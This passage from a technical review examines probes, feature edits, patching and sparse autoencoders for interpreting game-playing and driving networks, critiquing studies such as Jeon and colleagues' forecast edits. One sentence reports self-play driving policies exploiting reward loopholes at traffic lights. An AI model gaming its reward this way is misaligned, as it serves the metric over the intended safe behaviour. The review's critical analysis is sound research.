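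Finally, some experiments measure how an edit changes the output of another probe or decoder instead of the action. Adding *αw* to the features raises the probe's own score by construction, and will probably also change the output of another probe or decoder trained on the same labels. A light that turns red in MILE's decoded map would therefore not show that the policy uses that information. The test has to measure the planned path, the planned speed, or braking in closed loop. The decoded output is still needed to check the edit, since a null result means little if the decoded light never turned red.

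### Probes and edits together in game-playing networks

Research on planning in games offers good examples of a complete test. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The paper examines whether the network plans ahead even though it learned by trial and error and contains no explicit world model.

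The network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict, from the 32 numbers at one square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. The probe chooses among five possible answers, so it has only 160 weights. It did far better than probes given the board itself. Its predictions across the whole board formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which the network extended and revised as it computed.

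These routes could still have been a by-product that the network did not use. To test this, Bush and colleagues edited the features to represent a different route, and they report that doing so could steer the network into forming and carrying out the plan they had chosen. Driving networks with a bird's-eye-view grid have a similar layout, so the same procedure could work on them.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) had earlier combined probing and patching on Leela Chess Zero. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, and patching showed that the features at the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move Leela chose. The results come from positions where Leela finds a single best line, so they can show that look-ahead exists but not how common it is.

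Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later traced information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but found that this look-ahead depended heavily on the current position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that look-ahead can run normally inside Leela while other learned tendencies override it in the final choice of move. Similarly, a driving policy could respond to the traffic light on an empty road but follow the car in front in traffic, so a positive result from one kind of scene may not hold in the other.

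### Changing the picture instead of the features

An engineer can edit the camera image to turn a green light red, then check whether the decoded light and the plan change together. Editing the image requires no access to the network's features and keeps them closer to their normal range than editing the features directly would.

If changing the traffic light in a scene changes the probe's reading but not the plan, the policy isn't responding to the light in that scene, perhaps because it was already stopping for a queue. If both change, the probe and the planner may still be getting information about the light from different features.

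Combining an image edit with patching can test for this. Jin and Rinard explain the idea with an umbrella. Rain may make an employee take one directly, or because the forecast mentioned rain. To find out how much the forecast matters, one would force it to predict sun on a rainy day. The driving equivalent is

effect through the reading = plan(red image) − plan(red image, reading held at green)

The engineer gives the network a scene with a red light but sets the activation along the probe's direction to the value it has when the light is green. If the planned trajectory now continues through the light, and the result holds up under the same controls as any other patch, the light's effect on the plan passes through that direction.

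In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of readout, the written explanations that some driving models give for what they are about to do. They rewrote a model's explanation, had the model compute a new path, and measured the average distance between that path and the original. They then subtracted the distance caused by a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

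In 202 scenes from one dataset, the explanation generated by a model called AutoVLA included a decision to move left or right, and the model's path ended on that side in 187 of them. The explanation therefore predicted the path well, but replacing the decision with one from another scene moved the path only about 1 centimetre more than paraphrasing it did. Rewriting the decision moved the path 20 centimetres, deleting the text moved it 45 centimetres, and blanking the cameras moved it 2.4 metres.

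Alpamayo-1.5 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give, yet rewriting the decision moved the path 64 centimetres more than paraphrasing it did. How well a reading predicts the plan therefore doesn't show how much it affects the plan. The comparison with blanked cameras gives only a rough scale, since a model that has never driven without camera input may react oddly to losing it.

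### Removing objects from Alpamayo 1's view

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, combined image edits with a look inside the network. They worked with Alpamayo 1, a relative of Alpamayo-1.5 that likewise computes its path in a separate network, which they call the trajectory expert. From each of 210 nuScenes scenes they took one crowded frame and used an image generator to remove the detected objects one at a time, about 3,000 in all. For each edited image they computed the average deviation:

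AD = (1/*T*) Σ ‖ *p*ₜ(edited) − *p*ₜ(original) ‖

Here *p*ₜ is the planned position at step *t*, averaged over several sampled paths, and *T* is the number of steps.

Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Among the 119 lights whose colour the researchers could identify, removing a red one moved the path by 0.76 metres and a green one by 0.23. These averages look reasonable, but the results for individual objects do not. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. When the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds, only 40% of the objects ranked among a scene's top three stayed there.

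Much of this instability may be sampling noise, because Alpamayo 1 samples its paths at random. Panda and colleagues don't report how far the path moves between two runs on the same unedited image, or after an edit to an empty patch of road. Without those figures, it is hard to tell which deviations are responses to an object. The input was also unusual for the model, which received one still image from the front camera and zeros for all the other cameras.

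The researchers then compared the features with and without each object, measuring the difference as 1 minus the cosine similarity, so 0 means the two vectors point the same way. In the language model, the difference stayed flat for about 15 layers. It then grew to about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks by the end, but stayed near zero for cars. At the last token, which the researchers treat as the handoff to the trajectory expert, the median difference was only 0.0002.

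Panda and colleagues' figures for the vision encoder are doubtful. The differences were negative and about one ten-millionth in size, which looks like rounding error because a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. Panda and colleagues instead interpret them as a sign that the edited region is more consistent with itself. The measurement itself may be at fault, since it would be strange for a vision encoder to compute identical features for a bus and for the road behind it.

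Panda and colleagues sort the removals into four groups, according to whether the difference at the handoff and the change in the path's accuracy were above or below their medians:

| | Accuracy changed more than the median | Accuracy changed less |
|---|---|---|
| Larger difference at the handoff | "Coupled", 33.0% | "Decoupled", 16.9% |
| Smaller difference at the handoff | "Silent", 16.9% | "Transparent", 33.1% |

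If the two measures were unrelated, each group would hold 25%, so a larger difference at the handoff tends to go with a larger change in the path. The researchers take the silent group as evidence that some objects influence the path by a route other than the handoff token. That is possible, since the corresponding network in Alpamayo-1.5 can access everything in the vision-language part. But a split at the medians would put some removals in this group even if noise were the only cause. The same caution applies to their finding that the trajectory expert amplifies differences, typically by a factor of 47 to 106, because dividing by a difference close to zero gives a large ratio whatever changed the path.

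Comparing features shows where two runs differ, but Panda and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot identify which differences change the path. Patching could identify them. An engineer would run Alpamayo 1 on the image without the bus, insert the features from the original image at one layer, and see whether the original path returns. For the silent group, the engineer would restore only the handoff token in one run and everything except that token in another, using the same random seed for both.

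## Do driving policies predict other vehicles and plan by the prediction?

Jeon and colleagues carried out the closest driving equivalent of the Sokoban study. They decoded where other vehicles would go, edited that forecast inside the network, and checked whether the driven car's decoded plan changed. The plan changed in about three in five scenes. However, the forecasts were weak even before editing, and they did not test whether the edits made the car drive differently.

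### Two policies and a trajectory predictor

All three models in the study take as input lists of vehicles and road points from Waymo recordings, which last nine seconds, with ten time steps per second.

The behaviour-cloning policy is a transformer with 1.4 million weights. It takes five time steps as input and outputs a probability distribution over the driven car's next action. It computes 128 features for each vehicle, and its attention layers then add information about the road and the other vehicles to the driven car's features.

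The reinforcement-learning policy is trained by self-play. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), one policy controls up to 64 vehicles in a scene at once. Each vehicle is rewarded for reaching the point where the recorded driver ended up, and penalized for colliding or leaving the road. The policy receives only the current time step, so it has to infer where a vehicle is going from that vehicle's current position, speed and heading.

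SMART, the third model, predicts the trajectories of up to 32 vehicles from 11 time steps. It has no driven car, so Jeon and colleagues treated one vehicle as the driven car and its nearest neighbour as the other vehicle. Since SMART was trained to predict vehicles, a readable forecast in its features is unsurprising, as is a readable map in MILE's.

The reinforcement-learning policy drove much better than the behaviour-cloning policy, though it was trained on fewer scenes (10,000 compared with 80,000). On unseen scenes, it reached its goal 98.9% of the time and hit another vehicle 2.3% of the time, compared with 58.7% and 7.3% for behaviour cloning.

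Jeon and colleagues excluded scenes with traffic lights and overpasses when training the two policies because their simulator could not handle them, which reduced the number of scenes from more than 400,000 to about 90,000. The omission matters because self-play can produce bad driving at traffic lights. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies on the map of a real city and found that the policies exploited loopholes in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

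### How much of the future a probe can read

The probes predict which cell of an 8 by 8 grid a vehicle will occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. The grid extends 50 metres from the driven car in each direction, so each cell is 12.5 metres wide. With 128 features per vehicle and 64 cells, a probe has only 8,256 trainable parameters. Its score is the F1 for each cell, averaged over all cells. Guessing would score about 1.6%.

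The table shows the gain, in percentage points of F1, over a linear probe on the raw input.

| Policy and training scenes | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, 100 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Behaviour cloning, 10,000 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Behaviour cloning, 80,000 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
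| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

In behaviour cloning, the gain at one second grows until about 10,000 scenes and then levels off, while the gain at four seconds barely grows. SMART's gain is similar at one second but doesn't shrink at longer horizons, which is what one would expect of a model trained to predict whole trajectories.

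With reinforcement learning, the policy's goal-reaching rate rose from 87.5% to 98.9% as the number of scenes increased from 1,000 to 10,000, but the gain over the raw-input probe at four seconds fell from 6.8 points to slightly below zero. The best-performing policy in the study therefore has no linearly readable four-second forecast beyond what can be read from its input. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the policy increasingly favours the near future. The raw-input probe may also have improved, because all the vehicles follow the same policy and a better policy drives more predictably.

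The forecasts are also best for the manoeuvres that are most common in the training data. For behaviour cloning with 10,000 scenes, the one-second probe's accuracy was 12.8 points above the raw-input probe's for straight driving, 8.0 for turns and 3.5 for reversing. Straight and uncategorised trajectories make up more than 80% of the data, and reversing makes up less than 1%.

A gain of 7 points is hard to interpret without the absolute score. Jeon and colleagues report that F1 stayed below 10% for behaviour cloning, so the raw-input probe scored below 3%. Always predicting the vehicle's current cell should easily beat both probes, because a parked car will still be in the same cell a second later. The study doesn't include this baseline, or one that assumes each vehicle will keep its present speed and direction. A linear probe on raw speed and heading can't calculate the constant-velocity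 prediction, because it requires multiplying speed by the cosine of the heading. Features that only did this conversion would show a gain even if they encoded nothing about how traffic behaves.

The paper's list of inputs adds to the doubt, because for other vehicles it includes speed, size and goal coordinates but no current position. This may be a mistake, since Cornelisse and colleagues' agents receive the relative positions of other vehicles and not their goals. But if the list is correct, the policies receive each vehicle's destination as input, and part of the decoded forecast could be a copy of it.

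Winter and colleagues include a baseline of this kind for the driven car's speed, which assumes that the speed stays the same. They asked vision-language models what speed the car should have three seconds later and compared the answers with the recording. Even the best model's error was 6.5 km/h larger than the baseline's.

Jeon and colleagues also trained probes for the driven car's own future position, which they call its plan. For behaviour cloning, these probes scored above 50%, far better than the probes for other vehicles. But the policy receives the driven car's goal as an input, and a probe can often decode the route from the destination. With more training data, the plan became easier to decode from the late layers than from the early ones, while other vehicles' futures remained slightly easier to decode from the early layers. These differences were at most about two points at the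 one-second horizon.

### Close vehicles and late warnings

Most vehicles in a scene don't affect what the driven car should do. To test whether the features carry more information about the relevant ones, Jeon and colleagues compared the probability that the policy's probe and the raw-input probe gave to each vehicle's true future cell, and plotted the difference against the vehicle's distance from the driven car one second later.

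With 100 training scenes, the advantage of the policy's probe was barely related to how close a vehicle would be. With 10,000 or more, the advantage was clearly larger for vehicles that would be close, but among these it was no larger for vehicles that were approaching than for those moving away. More training data thus led the policies to discount distant vehicles, but not to single out the ones on a collision course.

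The researchers then looked at simulated collisions. For each grid cell, they compared the probability that the probe gave it shortly before the crash, *w*, with its average over whole episodes, *a*:

relative change = (*w* − *a*) / *a*

In the behaviour-cloning policy, the change was weak and spread out at four, three and two seconds before impact, and became concentrated around the driven car only in the last second. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many cells had fewer than 100 collisions and were left out.

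Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies represent the other vehicle too late to avoid it. A second does leave little time to brake. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in that time and needs 24 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared, the hardest braking in the self-play recipe of Cornelisse and colleagues.

It is less certain that the policy was late, because the paper does not state which probe horizon the comparison uses. Even a perfect one-second forecast should place the other vehicle next to the driven car only in the last second before the crash. The comparison also includes no near misses. If the signal is just as late when the car avoids a crash, lateness can't explain the crashes.

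### Removing the other vehicles

Jeon and colleagues randomly removed some or all of the other vehicles from 10,000 validation scenes and let the policies drive. With no other vehicles, both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards the goal, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. Performance dropped less for policies trained on more data.

They take this as a sign that the policies rely partly on other vehicles in a spurious way. The result shows that other vehicles affect the driving, but it has at least two less worrying explanations. Empty scenes are rare in the recordings, so the policies may be reacting badly to unfamiliar input. Other cars also show where the road goes, which is useful to a policy that receives at most 200 road points.

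In the appendix, Jeon and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the 100 scenes where performance differed most. In the example shown, the decoded plan collapses when the car is alone but recovers when there are other vehicles, even after a crash. They suspect that the collapse caused the poor driving, but by their description, the lone car crashed before its plan collapsed.

A more selective test would remove only vehicles that should not matter. *CausalAgents* (2022) did this for models that forecast motion, using human judgements of which vehicles influence the driver. It also removed the relevant vehicles as a check, since a model that ignored those would pass the first test for the wrong reason. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) criticizes this approach because people judged the vehicles one at a time, but the test removes them in groups. If two parked cars narrow the same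 stretch of road, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both clears the lane.

*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) instead removes one object query at a time from the planner's input and measures how far the plan moves:

*r* = ‖ plan(all queries) − plan(query replaced) ‖

The replacement is an average query or an empty one. A large *r* counts as spurious if the object could not physically affect the car, for example because it is distant, stationary and off the car's path. Random removal can't make this distinction because it removes both relevant and irrelevant vehicles.

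### Editing the forecast

The intervention comes closest to testing whether the policies plan by their predictions. Jeon and colleagues chose another vehicle and a cell where they wanted the network to expect it. They then changed that vehicle's 128 early features, *g*, by adding the probe's weights for the chosen cell, averaged over the four horizons:

*g′* = *g* + (*α*/4)(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄)

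Here *w*₁ to *w*₄ are the weights of the probes for one to four seconds ahead, and *α* sets the strength. The remaining layers ran as usual, and a probe decoded the driven car's plan from the late features.

The researchers used this edit in two ways. In "adaptiveness" cases, they changed the other vehicle's forecast so that the driven car should respond, for instance by moving the forecast onto the car's decoded path. In "recovery" cases, the network's forecast was wrong and they replaced it with the correct one. They labelled 100 scenes by hand for each model and discarded unsuitable ones, such as those with no other vehicle.

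| Scenes where the decoded plan responded | Behaviour cloning | Reinforcement learning | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36 of 59 | 37 of 58 | 40 of 64 |
| Recovery | 8 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| Adaptiveness | 28 of 43 | 32 of 53 | 33 of 51 |
| Adaptiveness: change route | 20 of 23 | 12 of 21 | 13 of 23 |
| Adaptiveness: speed up | 4 of 15 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 18 |
| Adaptiveness: slow down | 4 of 5 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 9 |

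(SMART's last three rows add up to 34 of 50 rather than 33 of 51, a discrepancy in the paper itself.)

The overall rates are all between 61% and 64%. Recovery matters more for safety, but its sample sizes are very small. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as about 48%, and the other two models succeeded about half the time.

In roughly 70% of the relevant scenes, the decoded plans of the reinforcement-learning policy and SMART sped up when the car in front was expected to pull away. This is the most interesting result, because an edit that merely disrupted the network might cause erratic routes and perhaps braking, but probably not this response. Behaviour cloning mostly did not speed up, and its high score for route changes is harder to distinguish from the effects of disruption.

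### Does the forecast cause the plan?

Jeon and colleagues found that changing one vehicle's early features often changes what a probe decodes from the driven car's late features. Some effect of this kind is almost guaranteed in a network whose attention layers mix information between vehicles. This evidence does not establish their stronger conclusions that predictions of other vehicles causally affect the driven car's planning and that correcting those predictions leads to safer trajectories.

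The paper's main gap is that it measures the outcome with a probe and not by the policy's action. The behaviour-cloning policy outputs only its next action, which covers a tenth of a second of driving, so a decoded position four seconds ahead is not part of its output. The collisions that the paper describes corrected predictions as reducing are overlaps between decoded positions, not crashes in the simulator. Checking the action would have been easy, since the edited features pass through the layers that compute it.

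The grid makes the reading even less reliable. A cell is more than three lanes wide, so a full lane change can leave the decoded plan in the same column. The boundary between the two middle columns runs through the driven car, so when the car drives straight ahead, a sideways shift of half a metre can move its decoded position into a different column and look like a change of route.

Bush and colleagues ran a stricter test in Sokoban. They built levels with a short and a long solution and edited the network's features to represent the long one. An edit succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type (25 designs, each reflected and rotated) and repeated the test with random directions of similar length.

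Edits meant to send the player the long way round succeeded in 90–99% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 28–34% for edits using random directions. Edits meant to make the player push a box along the longer route succeeded in 56–81% of levels, compared with 4–32% for random directions. Because random edits can produce the desired behaviour this often, a 61% success rate in driving is hard to interpret without the rate for random edits.

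The appendix of Jeon and colleagues' paper does not give that rate. Its only control consists of five pictured recovery cases in which the researchers also set the other vehicle's forecast to a random cell:

- In two cases, one each from behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning, the decoded plan stayed as it was before the edit.
- In another behaviour-cloning case, the plan tended to stay in the same cell for longer.
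- In the other reinforcement-learning case, the plan led to a wrong destination after four seconds.
- In the SMART case, the plan became a zigzag.

These pictures suggest that the content of the forecast matters, since the correct cell helped and random ones did not. They also show that a random cell can change the plan. The five cases come from successful recoveries, and the paper gives no counts for the rest. An edit with a random cell still uses the probe's own weights, so it does not test a random direction. The study did not test random directions of matching length or edits to vehicles too far away to matter.

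Another possible artefact is that the edit leaks into the ego reading. Both probes use the same grid, and the network may encode "this cell" in a similar way for every vehicle. Attention could then carry part of the added direction into the driven car's features, moving its decoded position towards the edited cell without any planning. In one recovery case, the researchers straightened another vehicle's forecast and the driven car's plan straightened in the same way, as such a leak would produce. A leak would not explain the cases where the plan moves away from the other vehicle.

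People judged whether each plan had changed as it should. Jeon and colleagues don't describe a written rule for these judgements or report whether a second person agreed with them. A fixed rule, such as checking whether the decoded paths still overlap, would remove the need for judgement. The most convincing experiment would apply the edit at every step while the policy drives in the simulator, then compare braking and actual collisions with those after random edits of the same length.

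### Planners given perfect forecasts

Some planners take explicit forecasts of other vehicles as input, so researchers can replace the forecasts without a probe. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested several such planners, which, like the models above, work from lists of vehicles and a map. They ran each planner with its own learned forecasts, with the true future movements of the other road users, and with all forecasts set to zero. They measured closed-loop driving with a score out of 100 that combines collisions, progress, comfort and other measures. The simulated vehicles reacted to the car the planner was driving.

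| Planner | Ordinary scenes: learned / perfect / none | Difficult scenes: learned / perfect / none |
|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.2 / 64.0 / 54.8 | 37.3 / 25.1 / 21.7 |
| DIPP | 77.7 / 79.0 / 56.9 | 21.3 / 12.9 / 13.1 |
| GameFormer | 35.0 / 34.8 / 26.7 | 4.1 / 3.3 / 3.3 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 81.0 / 81.2 / 51.1 | 21.3 / 19.0 / 13.2 |

In ordinary scenes, replacing the forecasts with zeros lowered the planners' scores by 8 to 30 points, so the planners use the forecasts. Some of that drop may come from the zeros, which could place every vehicle at the same point. However, perfect forecasts changed the score by less than 1.5 points for three of the planners and lowered it by 4 for DTPP. In difficult scenes, perfect forecasts made every planner worse, though there were only 80 such scenes.

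In one example, DTPP avoided a pedestrian when it used its own inaccurate forecast but hit the pedestrian when given the true one. A planner trained alongside a flawed predictor may learn to compensate for the flaws and then plan worse with correct forecasts. With perfect forecasts, DTPP's overall score fell by 12 points, but it did significantly better on collisions in the difficult scenes.

These results make it risky to assume that correcting a policy's internal forecast will improve its driving. Distelzweig and colleagues measured driving in 1,118 ordinary scenes and found that better forecasts hardly improved it. Jeon and colleagues' recovery cases don't contradict these results, because the researchers chose scenes in which the forecast was visibly wrong.

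### Other readings of the future

Few other recent studies have probed driving policies for predicted futures, and those mostly concern the policy's own car. Winter and colleagues found that this car's speed three seconds ahead was easier to read from Alpamayo-1.5 than from general vision-language models. The probe may be reading little more than the car's current speed, which already predicts much of its future speed. They also fine-tuned models to state the future speed, and most of the improvement remained when they shuffled the video frames, so most of it did not depend on the order of events.

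Wang and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to predict the expert's path from the future states predicted by ForeDrive, the planner with a built-in world model. Shuffling those states across horizons raised the network's average error by 0.8 to 1.5 metres, whereas the same kind of shuffle had left ForeDrive's own score unchanged.

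## Can features found without labels be tied to driving decisions?

A probe trained on labels can find only what someone has labelled. Jeon and colleagues trained probes for the positions of vehicles, so their results can't show whether the same policies also encode a narrowing lane or a car that is about to park. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels, and researchers name them afterwards. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) counts a direction as interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

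Three studies have applied sparse autoencoders to networks that plan or forecast driving. They found directions that shift the output, but none has shown that a single direction both varies with the state of a traffic light and transmits the light's effect to the plan.

### Splitting features into a few directions

Gagvani and colleagues use the top-*k* form of the method, which has two steps:

*z* = ReLU(TopK(*Ex*, *k*))

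*x̂* = *Dz*

Here *x* is a feature vector from the frozen driving network, shifted and rescaled. The encoder *E* uses *x* to compute a score for each entry in the dictionary. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. Each column of *D* is a direction, and the output *x̂* is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its score. With four entries, *k* = 2 and scores of 0.2, 1.5, −0.4 and 0.9, the result is 1.5 times the second direction plus 0.9 times the fourth. A direction together with its score is called a *sparse feature*.

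Training adjusts *E* and *D* to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². Older versions add a penalty on the sum of the scores instead of fixing *k*. Neither loss has a term for whether features are recognisable to people or relevant to driving.

A sparse autoencoder can have a low reconstruction loss even if its dictionary lacks the right directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) on artificial vectors of 100 numbers, built from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others very rare. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variance. The top-*k* type recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three types only 7–9%, and almost all of those were the most common ones. This is a drawback for driving, where a person stepping into the road is much rarer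 than an empty lane.

Some sparse features in a dictionary also go unused. A sparse feature that never reaches the top *k* adds nothing to the reconstruction, so training on the ordinary loss doesn't change it. Gagvani and colleagues count a sparse feature as dead after 500 training steps without activity, and add a small loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Even so, 44 of their 384 sparse features were inactive on all 106,360 validation frames, and another 81 were active on fewer than 0.5% of them. They left all 125 out of their search for groups of related features. That cut-off would exclude a sparse feature that is active only for a hazard appearing in 500 of the validation frames.

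Their dictionary is also small, with 384 directions for a vector of 384 numbers. The language-model dictionaries in Korznikov and colleagues' tests have 32 times as many directions as the vector has numbers. The usual argument for a large dictionary is that a network can represent more things than its vector has numbers by giving them overlapping directions. If a driving network does this, a dictionary of 384 directions has to merge or omit some of those things.

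### From a direction to a name

Researchers usually name a sparse feature by looking at the scenes in which it is most active, but for text there are also automatic methods. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes one in which a language model drafts a description of the feature from some examples, then predicts which other passages will activate the feature. The feature's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions.

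The frames that activate a sparse feature most strongly can be a misleading guide to what it represents. A feature that is active on 5% of Gagvani and colleagues' validation frames is active on about 5,300, and the top 50 are less than 1% of those. The same 50 frames may also fit several interpretations. If they all show the back of a car at close range, the feature might represent "car ahead", "slow traffic", "approach to a junction" or the driven car's own low speed.

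Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, give an example from DINOv2, the general-purpose image network. They looked for a sparse feature that was active on pictures of Brazil, and found one. But the pictures that activated it most in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were of lamps. They treat a name as a hypothesis and test it by changing the sparse feature and observing the output. Their edit adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which makes it equivalent to

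*x′* = *x* + (*z′*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ) *d*ᵢ

where *d*ᵢ is the direction of sparse feature *i*, and *z*ᵢ and *z′*ᵢ are its scores before and after the edit. This is the same operation as adding a probe's direction, except that the direction comes from the dictionary. It therefore needs the same controls, such as random directions of equal size.

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models while keeping either the directions or the patterns of activation at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normally trained ones. Good names and successful edits are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network itself uses to represent a scene. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) similarly found that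 common scores don't always separate a trained network from one with random weights.

The names given to features may not apply after a second training run. As the title of *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) indicates, two dictionaries trained identically except for their random starting point can contain different sparse features. An engineer who finds a "pedestrian near the kerb" direction should check whether it also appears in another run.

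### Changing a forecast's speed

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) studied three networks that forecast traffic but do not drive a car: Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. Each receives a road user's recent motion, the map and the state of the traffic lights, and outputs six possible trajectories for that road user.

The researchers sorted motion into classes, such as low speed (under 25 km/h), moderate speed and high speed (over 50 km/h), and trained linear probes to predict the class from the networks' features. On Waymo recordings, a probe on RedMotion identified the speed class 94.5% of the time. On Argoverse 2, with trajectories of the same length, it was right 75.3% of the time. Always answering "low" would be right about 62% of the time on Waymo and 53% on Argoverse 2, judging by the overall make-up of the datasets. RedMotion receives past speed as an input and doesn't have to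 infer it, so the probe shows only that speed remains easy to read from the network's features.

Taş and Wagner built *control vectors* to change the forecasts. For speed, they computed the differences between the features of slow and fast road users and reduced them to one main direction. Adding a multiple of this direction to the features should raise the forecast speed, and subtracting one should lower it. In a second version, they computed the differences between the sparse features of slow and fast road users, then used the autoencoder's decoder to convert the result into a direction in the original feature space.

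Labels therefore determine the direction in both versions, and the autoencoder only refines it. No individual sparse feature gets a name. The refinement made little difference. On Waymo, forecast speed changed almost linearly with the vector's strength, with an R² of 0.969 without the autoencoder and 0.984 with it (1 would be perfectly linear). One unit of strength changed the speed by about 1%.

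The vector worked much less well on Argoverse 2, where the version without an autoencoder had an R² of 0.275 and couldn't reduce the forecast speed by more than 3%. Taş and Wagner connect this to the lower probe accuracy on that dataset. A direction fitted to poorly separated classes could plausibly give poor control, but two datasets are too few to establish the connection.

They also tested RedMotion on slower traffic than it was trained on, which they created by stretching the first half of each recorded future over the whole period. The average error of its best forecast fell from 3.27 metres without the control vector to 1.17 metres with the vector at a strength of −50, which their calibration had matched to a 50% drop in speed. This shows precise control over the forecast. However, they compared the result only with the uncorrected forecast, and because they knew how much they had slowed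 the traffic, simply halving the forecast distances might have worked as well.

The angles between the control vectors are the most useful result for naming features. In the autoencoder version, the slow-to-fast direction lies 9.5 degrees from the deceleration-to-acceleration direction and 7.8 degrees from the pedestrian-to-vehicle direction. Taş and Wagner expected this similarity, since vehicles move faster than pedestrians. But an engineer who found such a direction without labels could name it after speed, acceleration or type of road user, and the examples that score highest on it would support any of these names.

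Changing the turning direction also had unexpected effects. When the researchers pushed the features of a left-turning car strongly towards "right", the network predicted that the car would stand still. They suggest that the edit cancelled the left turn in the network's representation of the past. So the vector had the effect its name implies only in some contexts.

### Sparse features just before a trajectory scorer

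In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied the method to planning. They studied GTRS and iPad, two networks that score many candidate trajectories and choose the best. GTRS has separate outputs for parts of the score, including collisions, staying on the drivable area, obeying traffic lights and making progress. These outputs take each candidate's feature vector as input, and the researchers attached their autoencoder to that vector.

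Twelve autoencoders were trained for GTRS, and the one chosen has 256 sparse features, of which 64 are active at a time. It had no dead features and reproduced 99.5% of the variance. The two measures of interpretability assess how well the sparse features encode ego status, with a penalty for recognising individual recordings. The penalty is sensible because the benchmark, NAVSIM, contains many frames from the same drives. But GTRS receives ego status as an input, so a good result on these measures can't show that the features separate pedestrians from traffic lights.

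The researchers then estimated how much each sparse feature affects each output:

influence = (∂*f*/∂*z*ᵢ) × (*z*ᵢ − average of *z*ᵢ)

The estimated influence of sparse feature *i* on output *f* is the product of how fast *f* changes with the feature and how far the feature is from its average. For example, if a feature is 2 units above its average and the collision output falls by 0.1 per unit, its estimated influence is −0.2. This method needs no separate run for each feature, but it is accurate only if the output changes nearly linearly with the feature. The researchers therefore checked the largest estimates by patching, replacing each feature with its average and measuring the change in the output.

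To name the sparse features, Motzkus and Bernhard grouped those that tend to be active together, looked at the scenes that activated them most strongly, and computed heat maps of the parts of the camera image that contributed to each one. Several features seemed to respond to a car ahead, and differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Another seemed to respond to yellow road markings at left turns. They warn that the heat maps can be deceptive, for instance when a feature encodes the weather or the layout of the whole scene.

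The "car ahead" features affected all of GTRS's outputs, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard conclude that the network has learned a correlation, since a car close in front often means a junction or a light. They may be right, but the evidence allows other explanations. A sparse feature directly before the scorer will almost certainly affect the scores, whatever it represents. For each sparse feature, the analysis also used only the ten scenes in which it was most active. If sparse feature 58, their main example, actually encodes "queue at a red light", its effect on the traffic-light score is partly desirable. An engineer could test this by removing the car from the image but leaving the light, then checking whether feature 58 becomes less active.

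Another of their results better supports the name "car ahead". When they repeated the analysis for candidate trajectories that would probably hit the car ahead, the same sparse features had a much stronger effect on the collision outputs. This would be expected if the features represented a car ahead, but not if they represented the approach to a junction.

Motzkus and Bernhard also found that removing iPad's rear camera left the sparse features unchanged, and that the network's output had no measurable gradient with respect to that camera. This finding is useful in practice, but an engineer could have reached it without an autoencoder by examining only the output.

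### Removing three sparse features

The strongest claim in *Driving the Wrong Way* is that the sparse features can be used to correct errors. Motzkus and Bernhard selected feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several outputs, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with 177 and also influenced several outputs. They set all three to zero and scored the chosen trajectories on NAVSIM, where 1 is the best possible score.

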